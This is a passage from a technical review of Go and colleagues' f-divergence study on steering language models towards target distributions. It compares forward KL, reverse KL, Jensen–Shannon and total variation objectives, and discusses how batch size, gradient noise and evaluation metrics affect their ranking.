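The remaining two tasks use prompts and filter targets. Both come from earlier work on forward KL by several of the same researchers.

The summarisation task uses news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A summary passes if it contains at least four named entities, such as people, places or organisations, and all of them also occur in the article. This check is meant to discourage invented facts and is easy to compute, but it covers only names. In one TV-DPG summary that Go and colleagues print, the boxer Floyd Mayweather is "fighting for Manny Pacquiao in a series", although the article is about a fight between the two men. The summary still passes because both names are in the article.

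All versions increased the share of named entities that were consistent with the source. The summaries also became more similar to human-written reference summaries, as measured by ROUGE, a score for overlapping words, even though training did not use those references. JS-DPG converged better than KL-DPG. The sample summaries include some from TV-DPG, but Go and colleagues do not rank JS against TV for this task.

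For the code task, GPT-Neo-125M receives the first line of a Python function and writes the rest. The text passes if the Python interpreter can process the definition without raising an exception. The check does not test whether the function does what its name suggests. After training, more functions compiled, and the average number of violations of PEP8, the standard Python style guide, fell. JS-DPG again came closer to the target than KL-DPG.

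The two tasks show that the advantage of JS over forward KL also holds for different model architectures and for targets that change with the prompt. They provide no further evidence on how JS compares with reverse KL.

### Winners by task group

| Task group | Tasks | Objectives compared | Closest to the target | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | All four | JS overall; reverse KL on its own measure | Reverse KL on the other measures |
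| Words, filter target | 4 | Forward KL, TV, JS | TV and JS both beat forward KL | Forward KL |
| Words, tilted target | 4 | All four | TV, JS and reverse KL all beat forward KL | Forward KL |
| Gender balance and science | 1 | All four | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| Religious regard | 1 | All four | No winner named | TV held back by noise |
| Factual summaries | 1 | Forward KL, TV, JS | JS beats forward KL | Not stated |
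| Compilable code | 1 | Forward KL, TV, JS | JS beats forward KL | Not stated |

JS beat forward KL in every group for which Go and colleagues report that comparison, even though they had chosen the settings for forward KL. This is the most consistent finding in the study. They name JS as the best of the four objectives only for sentiment. Reverse KL did best on the biography task, and in the word tasks the reported success rates do not separate JS from TV or reverse KL.

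For most targets, the same one or two objectives did best by all the divergences, with sentiment the main exception. Go and colleagues had considered it plausible that each objective would at least do best on its own divergence. A policy that does best by every measure has probably just come closer to the target. If so, much of this ranking reflects how well each objective trains, and less of it reflects whether the divergence is mass-covering or mode-seeking.

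Go and colleagues don't state how many independent runs they did for the thirteen tasks. They give a number only for an appendix experiment, in which they trained a GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned on film reviews to return to the original GPT-2. They averaged those results over three runs with different random seeds. They say in the caption for the averaged word curves that they left out the standard deviations for clarity, but the curves combine four words, so this doesn't show that they ran any single word more than once.

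### Larger models

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They plotted alignment score and entropy. The alignment score rose steadily with model size for all four objectives, and the differences between the objectives remained, in the same general order.

These differences persisted in larger models, even though a more flexible policy may be able to represent the target better. This is evidence that the choice of divergence matters for more than just the smallest models. But each larger policy also had a larger reference model, and therefore a different target. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the policy grew while the target stayed fixed.

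Alignment score and entropy are also weak evidence of which policy is closest to its target. Reverse KL stayed at the high-alignment, low-diversity end of the order, but this does not show that JS fits best at every size. Go and colleagues expect their findings to extend to still larger models because the scores rise smoothly. This is a reasonable guess for sentiment, but they did not test different model sizes on the word tasks, where the weakness of forward KL seems to come from rare samples, or on the biography task, where reverse KL won.

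### The alignment–diversity frontier

Later papers tend to associate JS with the phrase "strikes a good balance". In the conference abstract by Go and colleagues, the phrase refers to a balance between alignment and diversity. The abstract of their workshop version, *Aligning Foundation Models for Language with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023), makes no claim for JS and concludes that different divergences suit different targets. An early preprint of the main paper already called JS a reasonable default, but it did not yet contain the experiment with larger models or the figure that supports the claim about balance.

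That figure plots alignment score and diversity for policies from four task groups, which together cover ten of the thirteen tasks: sentiment, the four words with filter targets, the same words with tilted targets, and gender balance. The paper normally measures diversity by entropy. The Pareto frontier in each group consists of the policies that no other policy beats on both measures. Go and colleagues report that RKL-DPG and KL-DPG "consistently represent two contrasting extremes", with high alignment and low diversity for reverse KL and the opposite for forward KL. JS-DPG lies between them and is on the frontier in all four groups.

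Being on the frontier is a fairly weak distinction when there are at most four policies. The policies with the highest alignment score and the highest diversity are always on it, because no other policy can beat them on that measure. If reverse KL and forward KL are the two extremes in every group, they are on the frontier as consistently as JS, except where reverse KL is unavailable. The figure also shows that JS offers an intermediate choice and that no competitor improves on both of its scores. Whether a developer should prefer that choice depends on how much diversity they will give up for a higher alignment score.

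The results for the word tasks don't quite fit the description of JS as a compromise. JS had the highest success rate of the four objectives on these tasks, and Self-BLEU-5 was nearly the same for all four. If those averages are right, JS aligned best and gave up very little variety, which would be better than a compromise, but the wide spreads make this uncertain.

The figure also doesn't plot distance from the target, which all four objectives are supposed to reduce. Every target has its own alignment score and entropy, and a policy can exceed either by moving away from the target. For example, under the tilted target for "amusing" at β = 0.1, 57% of texts should contain the word. A policy that used it in 80% of texts would score higher on alignment but match the target less well.

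## How sample size and gradient noise affect the ranking

In the word tasks, forward KL did worse than the other objectives even when Go and colleagues measured the result in forward KL, so training with it must have stopped short of its minimum. Sample size may be the cause, because f-DPG learns only from texts that the policy writes, and at the start almost none of them contain the required word. If that is the whole explanation, a large enough batch should close the gap. Go and colleagues tried a larger batch and ran related checks on the baseline, the partition function and the model family.

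### How often a batch contains the word

The table gives the number of texts with each word that one can expect in a batch from the untrained model.

| Word | Frequency | Batch of 258 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| restaurant | 6 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| amusing | 6 in 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Wikileaks | 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.016 |

About 77% of first batches contain no "amazing" when the batch size is 258 texts, compared with 13% when it is 2,048. The larger batch also cuts the average wait for the first "Wikileaks" from about 480 batches to about 60. On a filter target, a batch without the word contains no text for the model to imitate, so the update can only make all of the batch's texts slightly less probable.

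The word tasks ran for 5,000 epochs. If an epoch is one batch, as in the work of Korbak and colleagues, a run used about 1.3 million texts. GPT-2 would write "Wikileaks" about ten times in that many texts before any fine-tuning. The policy uses the word more often as it learns, but its early progress depends on a few examples.

These frequencies are uncertain because the papers report different values. Khalifa and colleagues list "Wikileaks" as ten times more common than Go and colleagues do, and Korbak and colleagues list "amazing" as ten times rarer than Go and colleagues do. Go and colleagues' values are probably the better ones, because in each case the third paper agrees with them, at least to the order of magnitude. If Khalifa and colleagues' figure for "Wikileaks" is right, the first example would appear after about 48 small batches.

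An earlier set of results also suggests that rarity holds forward KL back. Khalifa and colleagues trained a biography model with forward KL and no baseline, asking for half the biographies to be about women and all of them to be about one profession. They ran this for four professions:

| Profession | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% |
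| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The policy ended further from 100% on topics that were rarer at the start. This pattern comes from only four topics, and some may be harder to write about than others. But in 17 other tasks, the average success rate was also still rising when Khalifa and colleagues stopped training after 30,000 steps.

### Larger batches

Korbak and colleagues measured how batch size affects training with forward KL. They trained a model to use the word "amazing" with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts, with and without a baseline. With a baseline, the policy used the word in half its texts after one million samples at a batch size of 256, and after four million at 2,048. The larger batch therefore needed about half as many updates (1,950 instead of 3,900) but four times as many samples. Without a baseline, the policy trained on batches of 256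 never reached 50%.

This helps to interpret KL-DPG's 45% success rate in the four word tasks. The budget was 1.3 million texts, about as many as Korbak and colleagues had needed to reach 50% on "amazing", and two of the other words are much rarer, so KL-DPG was probably still far from finished. The comparison is rough because Korbak and colleagues drew their texts from an older copy of the policy, which they replaced whenever the new one came closer to the target.

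Go and colleagues then compared all four objectives with a batch size of 2,048, again using "amazing" but with the reward-tilted target. The larger batch reduced KL-DPG's variance, and they concluded that KL-DPG needs large batches, but it still did worse than the other three.

Small batches explain part of the deficit on "amazing", but the deficit remained with eight times as many texts per update. How far this result extends to the other three words is unclear, because they are all rarer. A batch of 2,048 texts contains about two examples of "amazing" from the start, while a batch would need about 250,000 texts to contain two examples of "Wikileaks". Even "amusing" is scarcer in a batch of 2,048 than "amazing" is in a batch of 258.

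### The first update is the same for all the divergences

Go and colleagues suspect that KL-DPG trails because its pseudo-rewards have high variance. As evidence, they report that the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards in each batch is much larger for forward KL than for the other divergences. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that much of this difference can come from the units in which the pseudo-rewards are measured.

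At the first step towards a filter target, each pseudo-reward takes only two values, one for passing texts and one for failing ones. Subtracting its average leaves

c · (b(x) − Z)

where b(x) is 1 for a passing text and 0 for a failing one, and c is the gap between the two values. It equals 1/Z for forward KL, ln(1 + 1/Z) for JS and 1 for TV. On the same batch, the three gradient estimates therefore differ only by the factor c, which multiplies the signal and the noise alike.

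| First step on the "amazing" filter | c | Standard deviation | Standard deviation divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| JS | 6.9 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| TV | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The pseudo-rewards of forward KL vary about 145 times as much as those of JS, but the forward-KL gradient is no noisier relative to its size. The same argument applies to the reward-tilted target when the reward is 0 or 1, and in that case it also covers reverse KL. With β = 0.1, the gap c between the pseudo-rewards of outputs with reward 1 and reward 0 is about 957 for forward KL, 10 for reverse KL, 6.8 for JS and 1 for TV.

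The proportionality stays exact as long as the policy keeps the passing texts in the right proportions to one another. If a fraction s of its samples pass, p/π is 1/s for every passing text, and s replaces Z in the formulas for c. The scale therefore changes during training, and it does so differently for each divergence. As s rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the standard deviation of the centred pseudo-reward falls from 31.6 to 1 for forward KL, but rises from 0.22 to 0.55 for JS and from 0.032 to 0.5 for TV.

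This could matter because Go and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. With its usual settings, Adam averages the squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. A constant factor such as c cancels out, but a factor that falls quickly does not, because the large early gradients keep the later steps small. Training with forward KL would then be slower than with JS or TV for a reason that has little to do with sampling. A larger batch would not fix this, because it reduces the noise by the same factor early and late in training. This is one possible reason KL-DPG still trailed at 2,048. Testing it would require a separate learning rate for each divergence, or another optimiser.

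The derivation also assumes an exact baseline. KL-DPG has one from the start if Z is correct. The other versions use moving averages over roughly the last hundred batches, which are based on little data early in training. If anything, this difference should have favoured forward KL.

### Noise from texts the policy neglects

The policy does not learn all passing texts at the same rate. It might soon write "amazing" in product reviews and hardly ever in fiction. The values of p/π then spread out, and here forward KL does have a noise problem of its own. The average square of its pseudo-reward is

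E_π[ (p(x)/π(x))² ] = Σₓ p(x)²/π(x) = 1 + χ²(p‖π)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is Σ (p − π)²/π. Because p/π averages 1, χ² is exactly its variance. For the untrained model and the "amazing" filter it is 999, and the square root of that is the 31.6 in the table above.

A policy can have a moderate forward KL and an enormous χ², because χ² squares the ratio while forward KL takes its logarithm. The reverse cannot happen. By Jensen's inequality,

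1 + χ²(p‖π) ≥ exp( KL(p‖π) )

Dividing the batch size by 1 + χ² gives the effective sample size, a common estimate of how many equally weighted samples a weighted batch is equivalent to. At a forward KL of 2, within the range of the sentiment task, a batch of 258 texts has an effective size of at most 35 and a batch of 2,048 at most 277, and the true values can be far lower.

Suppose a group of texts makes up 1% of the target but only 0.001% of the policy's output. The policy writes one of them about once in 390 batches of 258, or once in 49 batches of 2,048. When one does appear, its forward-KL pseudo-reward is 1,000, enough to outweigh everything else in a small batch. The other batches contain no sign that the group is missing. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is too small or much too large.

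The JS pseudo-reward for the same text is 6.2, so a single appearance barely disturbs training. However, measured from the value at p = π, the average push towards the group is about 160 times weaker under JS than under forward KL, and the scale of JS near the target accounts for only a factor of two of this. JS gains stability by leaving out most of the correction rather than by estimating it more precisely. That is sensible with few samples, which would give a poor estimate of the correction anyway, but with very many samples forward KL would restore the missing group much sooner. Clipping large ratios, a common remedy in training on verified answers, similarly trades accuracy for stability.

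This mechanism fits the overall pattern better than the first-step variance does. It explains why KL-DPG improves with a larger batch and might still need far more than 2,048 texts. Go and colleagues plotted the spread of KL-DPG's pseudo-rewards, which estimates the square root of χ². This estimate cannot be used to separate the effect of neglected texts from that of the optimiser, because both explanations involve a high χ² early in training. The estimate can also be misleadingly low when a batch happens to contain no neglected texts.

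### Baselines and the partition function

When Go and colleagues removed the baseline on the tilted "amazing" target, all four versions did worse, and RKL-DPG worsened the most. They attributed this to its large negative pseudo-rewards. At the first step, with β = 0.1, reverse KL gives each of the 99.9% of texts without the word a pseudo-reward of −4.1, while the gap between passing and failing texts is only 10. The corresponding figures are −0.65 and 6.8 for JS, and 0.04 and 957 for forward KL. Giving every failing text the same pseudo-reward has an effect that cancels out on average but adds noise in a finite batch. By this measure, TV should also benefit greatly from a baseline, since its pseudo-reward for failing texts is −0.5 and its gap is 1.

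We can learn little about reverse KL as a divergence from this result. In an appendix, Go and colleagues prove that adding any multiple of t − 1 to the generator f(t) leaves the divergence unchanged but shifts every pseudo-reward by a constant. Using a baseline is therefore equivalent to choosing another generator. For example, replacing t log t with t log t − t + 1 makes the reverse-KL pseudo-reward zero when p and π agree, as it already is for JS. So how well a method trains without a baseline depends partly on which of several equivalent generators the researchers chose.

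For forward KL, the baseline matters little at the first step and a lot near the end. Once the policy is close to the target, every text has a pseudo-reward of about 1, and the useful information is in the small differences from 1. Subtracting a baseline of 1 leaves only those differences. This is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' report that a small-batch run failed without a baseline.

Korbak and colleagues also measured the variance of the gradients, over three seeds on each of two tasks, and found that the baseline reduced it. This is more direct evidence of gradient noise than the spread of pseudo-rewards, but it covers only forward KL. Comparing divergences this way would require dividing each variance by the squared length of the average gradient to remove the effect of scale.

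They also prove that the best constant to subtract is a weighted average of the rewards that gives more weight to texts with a larger ∇log π(x). It equals the plain average only if the rewards are uncorrelated with the squared size of those gradients. The plain average that Go and colleagues used may therefore suit some divergences better than others.

The remaining check on this target concerned Z. With a reward of 0 or 1, one can calculate Z from the word's frequency r:

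Z = 1 − r + r · exp(1/β)

For "amazing" at β = 0.1, this is about 23. The running estimates converged to the true value for all four objectives, and policies trained with the true value did not differ meaningfully. Errors in Z are therefore unlikely to explain the ranking on this target.

This is expected for the two KLs, because a wrong Z multiplies every forward-KL pseudo-reward by the same factor and adds the same constant to every reverse-KL one. With a matching baseline, neither change affects the direction of the gradient. JS and TV are more sensitive to errors in Z, because Z determines which texts count as under-produced. Z is also harder to estimate for filter targets than for the tilted target in this experiment. Until the first sampled text passes the filter, the estimate of Z is zero and the formula for p(x) is undefined. With "Wikileaks", this would last for hundreds of batches.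 In tasks with prompts, researchers may have to estimate Z separately for each prompt from a small group of answers, which can bias the gradient.

### A target inside the model family

In the most informative of the four checks, Go and colleagues trained the film-review model for 8,000 epochs to return to the original GPT-2. The policy and target have the same architecture, which rules out mis-specification.

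RKL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG improved quickly and steadily. KL-DPG improved slowly in forward KL, reverse KL and JS, and moved away from the target in TV. All four divergences have the same minimum here, so a worse minimum cannot explain the difference. Go and colleagues again point to the variance of KL-DPG's pseudo-rewards. This argument is stronger here than in the word tasks because p/π takes a different value for almost every text, so the first-step equivalence does not apply. A model trained on film reviews rarely writes the news stories, lists and program code that the original GPT-2 produces, so the ratio is very large for some texts from the first batch on.

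The same reasoning suggests that forward KL should work better in the opposite direction, from GPT-2 to the film-review model, because GPT-2 already writes some reviews. Go and colleagues ran that experiment and include the curves in an appendix without discussing them.

RKL-DPG's entropy dropped sharply at first, as expected of a mode-seeking objective, then recovered as the policy spread over the rest of the target. So an early loss of diversity under reverse KL is not always permanent. In Dymetman's miniature experiment, where the model could also represent its target, the collapsed policy did not recover when β was small. One difference is that the target here, the original GPT-2, is much broader than a filter or a strongly tilted distribution, so reverse KL penalises exploration less.

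After fine-tuning on film reviews, the model had lost its modest ability to summarise news articles when prompted with "TL;DR:" after the text. Matching the original distribution also restored most of this ability, as measured by ROUGE, although Go and colleagues used no articles or summaries in training.

The target in this experiment is GPT-2, so one can also sample from it directly. Khalifa and colleagues note that if the texts come from the target p itself, their forward-KL method becomes ordinary supervised training. Every text then has a weight of 1, which removes the noise from large ratios, but the objective is still forward KL. The poor results of KL-DPG are therefore evidence against estimating forward KL from the policy's own samples, not against forward KL as an objective.

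Go and colleagues did not compare against supervised training. For a filter target, one could sample texts from the reference model and train on those that pass the filter. The 1.3 million texts of a single word run would yield about 1,300 examples for "amazing", which may be enough to fine-tune a small model, and about ten for "Wikileaks", which is too few.

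## How the evaluation metric affects the ranking

Of the measures in the 2023 study, only the four divergences have a known best value, which is zero. For the others, the best value is the target's, and a policy can be above or below it. In their figure captions, Go and colleagues mark higher alignment scores, higher entropy and lower KL from the reference model as better, but each is better only until it reaches the target's value.

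| Measure | Value when the policy matches the target | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | A dropped region, if the estimate uses only the policy's samples |
| Reverse KL | 0 | Dropping half the target adds only 0.69 |
| TV and JS | 0 | Extreme under-production of rare texts |
| Alignment score | The target's average | The same passing text on every draw |
| KL from the reference model | KL(p‖a) | A move in the wrong direction |
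| Entropy | The target's entropy | Equal variety among the wrong texts |
| Self-BLEU | The target's Self-BLEU | Varied nonsense |
| Distinct-1 | The target's Distinct-1 | The same text on every draw |
| Perplexity under another model | The target's perplexity | The same fluent text on every draw |
| ROUGE and other task scores | The target's score | Collapse onto one good answer per prompt |

### The target's own success rate

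In the word tasks, the success rate of a reward-tilted target follows from the frequency r of the word in the reference model's texts:

s = r·exp(1/β) / (1 − r + r·exp(1/β))

| Word | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | KL(p‖a) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% | 6.4 |
| restaurant | 8% | 93% | over 99.9% | 6.6 |
| amusing | 0.9% | 57% | over 99.9% | 4.9 |
| Wikileaks | 0.1% | 15% | over 99.9% | 1.3 |
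| Average | 5.5% | 65% | over 99.9% | 4.8 |

Go and colleagues state β = 0.1 only for the sentiment task. At that value, JS ranks first because its 66% is closest to the correct average, and a policy that averaged 80% would have ranked below TV and reverse KL, both at 60%. At β = 0.05, the highest success rate would be the best. At β = 0.2, all four objectives would have overshot the correct average by about 40 points or more, with forward KL the closest. A value of 0.2 is unlikely, because training starts below the target and all four divergences penalise overshooting.

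If the reported averages for JS, TV and forward KL also include the filter targets, the correct value for those three is about 83%. JS would then be 17 points short, TV 23 and forward KL 38. Reverse KL would still be five points from its own correct value of 65%.

The average can be correct even when the errors on single words are large. If the policy for each word used that word in 66% of its texts, it would be 30 points too low on "amazing" and 51 points too high on "Wikileaks". For any feature with values between 0 and 1, the gap between the policy's average and the target's is a lower bound on TV, so these two policies would have a TV of at least 0.30 and 0.51, respectively. The alignment score can therefore show that a policy is far from its target, but not that it is close.

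The task definition specifies the correct averages for gender balance and religious regard, but one has to estimate the correct average for sentiment. The target weights each text by φ(x)¹⁰, so its average score is the average of φ¹¹ under the reference model divided by the average of φ¹⁰ under the same model. Without that number, one cannot tell whether RKL-DPG's alignment score, the highest of the four, is higher than the target's average.

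### KL from the reference model

A policy that matched the tilted "amazing" target would have a KL(π‖a) of 6.4, so a policy with a KL of 3 has not moved far enough, even if it has preserved the original model well.

Researchers often plot reward against KL(π‖a) and prefer policies with more reward at the same KL(π‖a). For a tilted target, this amounts to ranking policies by reverse KL, because of the identity that links RLHF to reverse-KL matching.

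One possible policy for "amazing" at β = 0.1 uses the word in every text but drops two thirds of the passing texts. Another keeps all texts in the right proportions within the passing and failing groups but uses the word only 45% of the time.

| Policy | KL(π‖a) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes, drops two thirds of passing texts | 8.0 | 1.14 | ∞ | 0.68 |
| Passes 45% of the time, drops nothing | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

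The two would look almost equal on a plot of reward against KL, although they differ greatly in forward KL. Such plots are a fair test of how well a method optimises the RLHF objective, but they favour reverse KL when used to choose a divergence.

Sampling noise can also affect estimates of KL(π‖a). In an experiment with film reviews, *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) traces a high standard deviation to rare negative reviews that were probable under the reference model but not under the fine-tuned one. Its estimator reduces the noise by averaging exactly over all possible next tokens at each step, instead of using only the sampled one.

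### Entropy, Self-BLEU and Distinct-n

Suppose the reference model produces 1,000 texts with equal probability and 100 of them pass a filter. The reference model has an entropy of 6.9 nats and the target has 4.6. The policy starts as the reference model, so training has to reduce its diversity. Matching the target's entropy is not enough, because a policy that spread its probability evenly over 100 failing texts would also have an entropy of 4.6 nats, but its TV from the target would be 1.

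Reverse KL's lower entropy in the sentiment task could therefore be an error or an improvement, depending on the target's entropy. Zucchet and Linderman's rule gives some reason to suspect that forward KL overshoots the target's entropy when it cannot match the target, so the high diversity of KL-DPG on the alignment–diversity plot may be partly an error.

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that researchers rarely use diversity measures alone, because increasing variety can reduce quality. Distinct-n, which extends Distinct-1 to sequences of n words, also tends to fall as texts get longer, so *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) compares it only at fixed sizes.

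Distinct-1 measures repetition only within each text, so a policy that always produced the same sentence of 40 different words would get a perfect score of 1. This explains how reverse KL could get almost the same Distinct-1 score as the other divergences on sentiment while repeating itself more between texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting Self-BLEU together with compression ratios and the repetition of long word sequences, because the three correlate only weakly.

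For filter targets, the correct Self-BLEU and Distinct-1 values are those of the reference model's texts that pass the filter. These texts are easy enough to collect when the filter only requires a word like "amazing".

### Perplexity and task scores

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that the logarithm of a policy's perplexity under another model equals the policy's KL divergence from that model plus the policy's entropy, both measured per token. A policy can therefore improve its perplexity just by becoming less varied. If entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token and the KL stays the same, perplexity falls by about 10%.

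In the sentiment results, reverse KL had a perplexity of 53, compared with 59 for forward KL, which Go and colleagues took as a sign of better texts. But its entropy was also 8 nats lower, or 0.2 nats per token over 40 tokens. That drop alone would have reduced perplexity from 59 to about 48. Since perplexity fell only to 53, the reverse-KL policy was, by this estimate, further from the judging model than the forward-KL policy. The calculation is rough, because the entropy values have wide spreads and the reported perplexity may be an average over separate texts, but the lower perplexity is still not good evidence of better writing.

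Perplexity can also improve when a model has collapsed completely. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, started with 512 real web texts that had a perplexity of 15.14 and an average within-text word entropy of 5.443. They replaced the collection with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and within-text entropy rose to 5.735, so both scores appeared to improve. (The entropy that Go and colleagues report covers the whole distribution over texts and would have fallen to zero.)

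Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, can also affect a ranking. Pynadath and colleagues describe three diffusion language models (which generate text by gradually refining it) whose perplexity ranking reversed after small temperature changes. They recommend testing each model at several temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. Go and colleagues plot alignment against diversity with one point per objective, and some of the distance between those points might disappear if they sampled each policy at several temperatures.

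Perplexity directly measures how close a policy is to the target if one scores texts from the target under the policy, rather than the other way around. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) explains that the average negative log-probability is then the target's entropy plus forward KL, and the target's entropy is the same for every policy. With enough target texts, this average ranks policies by forward KL without knowing Z.

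Task scores such as ROUGE measure usefulness, which may differ from closeness to the target. The summarisation target does not depend on human-written summaries, so a policy could exceed its target's ROUGE score. ROUGE is easier to interpret in the experiment that returned a fine-tuned model to the original GPT-2, because the original model's score is the one to match.

### Regions the policy never samples

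Importance sampling, which Go and colleagues used for all four divergences, can miss the most serious kind of collapse if the samples come only from the policy being tested. Suppose the policy gives a total probability of 0.000001 to a region that contains half the target. The chance that 10,000 samples all miss the region is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

although the region adds

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.000001) ≈ 6.6

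to forward KL. If the policy has the right proportions in the other half and Z comes from the same samples, every divergence appears to be zero.

| Divergence | True value | Estimate when no sample falls in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 6.2 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 0 |
| TV | 0.50 | 0 |
| JS | 0.22 | 0 |

(The true forward KL is slightly below 6.6 because the texts in the other half are over-produced and contribute −0.35.)

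The estimates are all wrong because the samples cover only half the target. The estimate of Z is therefore half its true value, and the covered half appears to be the whole distribution. f-DPG has a partial safeguard, because it also estimates Z from texts drawn earlier in training. If an earlier policy still covered the missing half, the estimate of Z may be correct, and the average of p/π over new samples would then be 0.5 instead of 1. Researchers could report this average along with the divergences as a simple check.

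Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL(p‖π)) samples. For the untrained model, that means 1,000 texts for the "amazing" filter and 125,000 for "Wikileaks". In the example above, the rule gives only about 500, although it would take a million samples to expect one from the missing region. The rule works best when log(p/π) stays near its average, but in that example log(p/π) takes two very different values.

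Beyond this threshold, more samples help only slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples. Comparing collections of text without using probabilities does not avoid the problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that with N samples, no such method can guarantee a lower bound on KL above the order of ln N for arbitrary distributions.

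### Bounds from both sides

Samples from the target itself would reveal the missing region quickly. Half of them would fall in it, so the chance that 20 samples all missed it would be about one in a million. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use such samples to estimate both KLs. With P(x) as the unnormalised target score,

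KL(π‖p) = E_π[ log π(x) − log P(x) ] + log Z

KL(p‖π) = E_p[ log P(x) − log π(x) ] − log Z

In the sum of the two KLs, log Z cancels. To get each one separately, Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from below and above:

1. For the lower bound, draw K texts from a model q, average the weights P(x)/q(x), and take the logarithm. On average, the result is no higher than log Z.
2. For the upper bound, replace one of the K texts with an exact sample from the target and repeat the calculation. On average, the result is no lower than log Z.

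Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. In the missing-region example, if q is the policy and K = 10,000, the lower bound would be about 0.6 below log Z and the upper bound 1.6 above it. Researchers could tell from this gap of more than 2 nats that their samples do not cover the target, even though the ordinary estimates are all zero.

For rare targets, the bounds may need a better sampler than the reference model. Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts at once, copies the promising ones and drops the others. They train "twist functions" to predict how promising each partial text is. In one test, the target contained only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Importance sampling from the reference model generally produced no such stories. Using the twist functions to choose each token gave tight bounds with far fewer samples.

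The upper bound's main limitation is that it requires an exact sample from the target. Exact samples are easy to obtain when the reference model's texts pass a filter reasonably often. They could also be obtained in principle for the sentiment target of Go and colleagues, by accepting each text from GPT-2 with probability φ(x)¹⁰. A text with a score of 0.95 would be accepted about 60% of the time. But Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples for a toxicity target with the same tenth power.

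*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) later avoids this requirement by estimating log Z − KL(π‖p) from the sampler's own texts. Since log Z is the same for every method on a given target, this estimate ranks methods by reverse KL without giving its actual value. Like reverse KL, it puts little weight on regions of the target that the sampler misses.

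*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) argues that the sequential Monte Carlo bound on KL may be loose and cannot be applied to other methods, so it uses a weaker measure of closeness instead. The second objection does not affect a trained policy, because its probabilities are available and the two KL formulas apply to it directly. Sequential Monte Carlo is then needed only to estimate Z.

### When one objective wins on every divergence

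In most of the 2023 tasks, the same one or two objectives did best on every divergence, which suggests that training with them worked better. On sentiment, however, reverse KL did best only when measured by reverse KL.

Zhao and colleagues found both patterns when they compared DPG, which minimises forward KL, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm used here to minimise reverse KL. The tasks were writing toxic stories, writing one-star product reviews, and infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens to fit the 10 that follow.

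| Task | Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | DPG (forward KL) | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Toxic stories | PPO (reverse KL) | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| One-star reviews | DPG (forward KL) | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| One-star reviews | PPO (reverse KL) | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Infilling | DPG (forward KL) | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 4.90 ± 0.03 |
| Infilling | PPO (reverse KL) | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 |

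On toxic stories, each method did best on the divergence it minimised, so the choice between them depends on which error matters more. On infilling, DPG did much better on both divergences. Zhao and colleagues think this is likely because DPG had exact target samples to learn from, while PPO used only its own output. DPG also had better averages on reviews, although the reverse KL ranges overlap slightly.

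Forward KL was usually the weakest objective in the 2023 study, so its results here support the view that training from rare samples was the problem. The review target is also milder. It multiplies the reference probability by the classifier's score once instead of ten times, so p/π varies less. Zhao and colleagues did not test JS or TV, so we can't tell from their results whether JS would still outperform forward KL under these conditions.

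One reason to be careful with the optimisation explanation is that Go and colleagues' four divergence estimates rely on the same kind of samples and the same Z, so they can all be wrong together. A policy that had dropped a large region of the target could appear best on every measure. This would be easy to check in the experiment with the original GPT-2 as the target, because GPT-2's probabilities sum to one, so Z is 1, and anyone can sample from it. Averaging log p(x) − log π(x) over texts sampled from GPT-2 would estimate forward KL without reweighting, and would test whether KL-DPG ranks below the other three.

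## Experiments that train on verified correct answers

In their code task, Go and colleagues used a program to check only whether each text compiled. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models for reasoning, a program marks each answer as right or wrong. RLVR often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less varied across many. As a result, the same model without RLVR can solve more problems if both get enough attempts.

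Kruszewski and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, blame this on reverse KL. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model towards a filter target for each problem. This target is the reference model's distribution with incorrect answers removed, so it is always correct on any problem the reference model can solve at all. A policy therefore can't exceed the target's success rate, whereas it could with the tilted word targets.

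### Why reverse KL cannot aim at the filter

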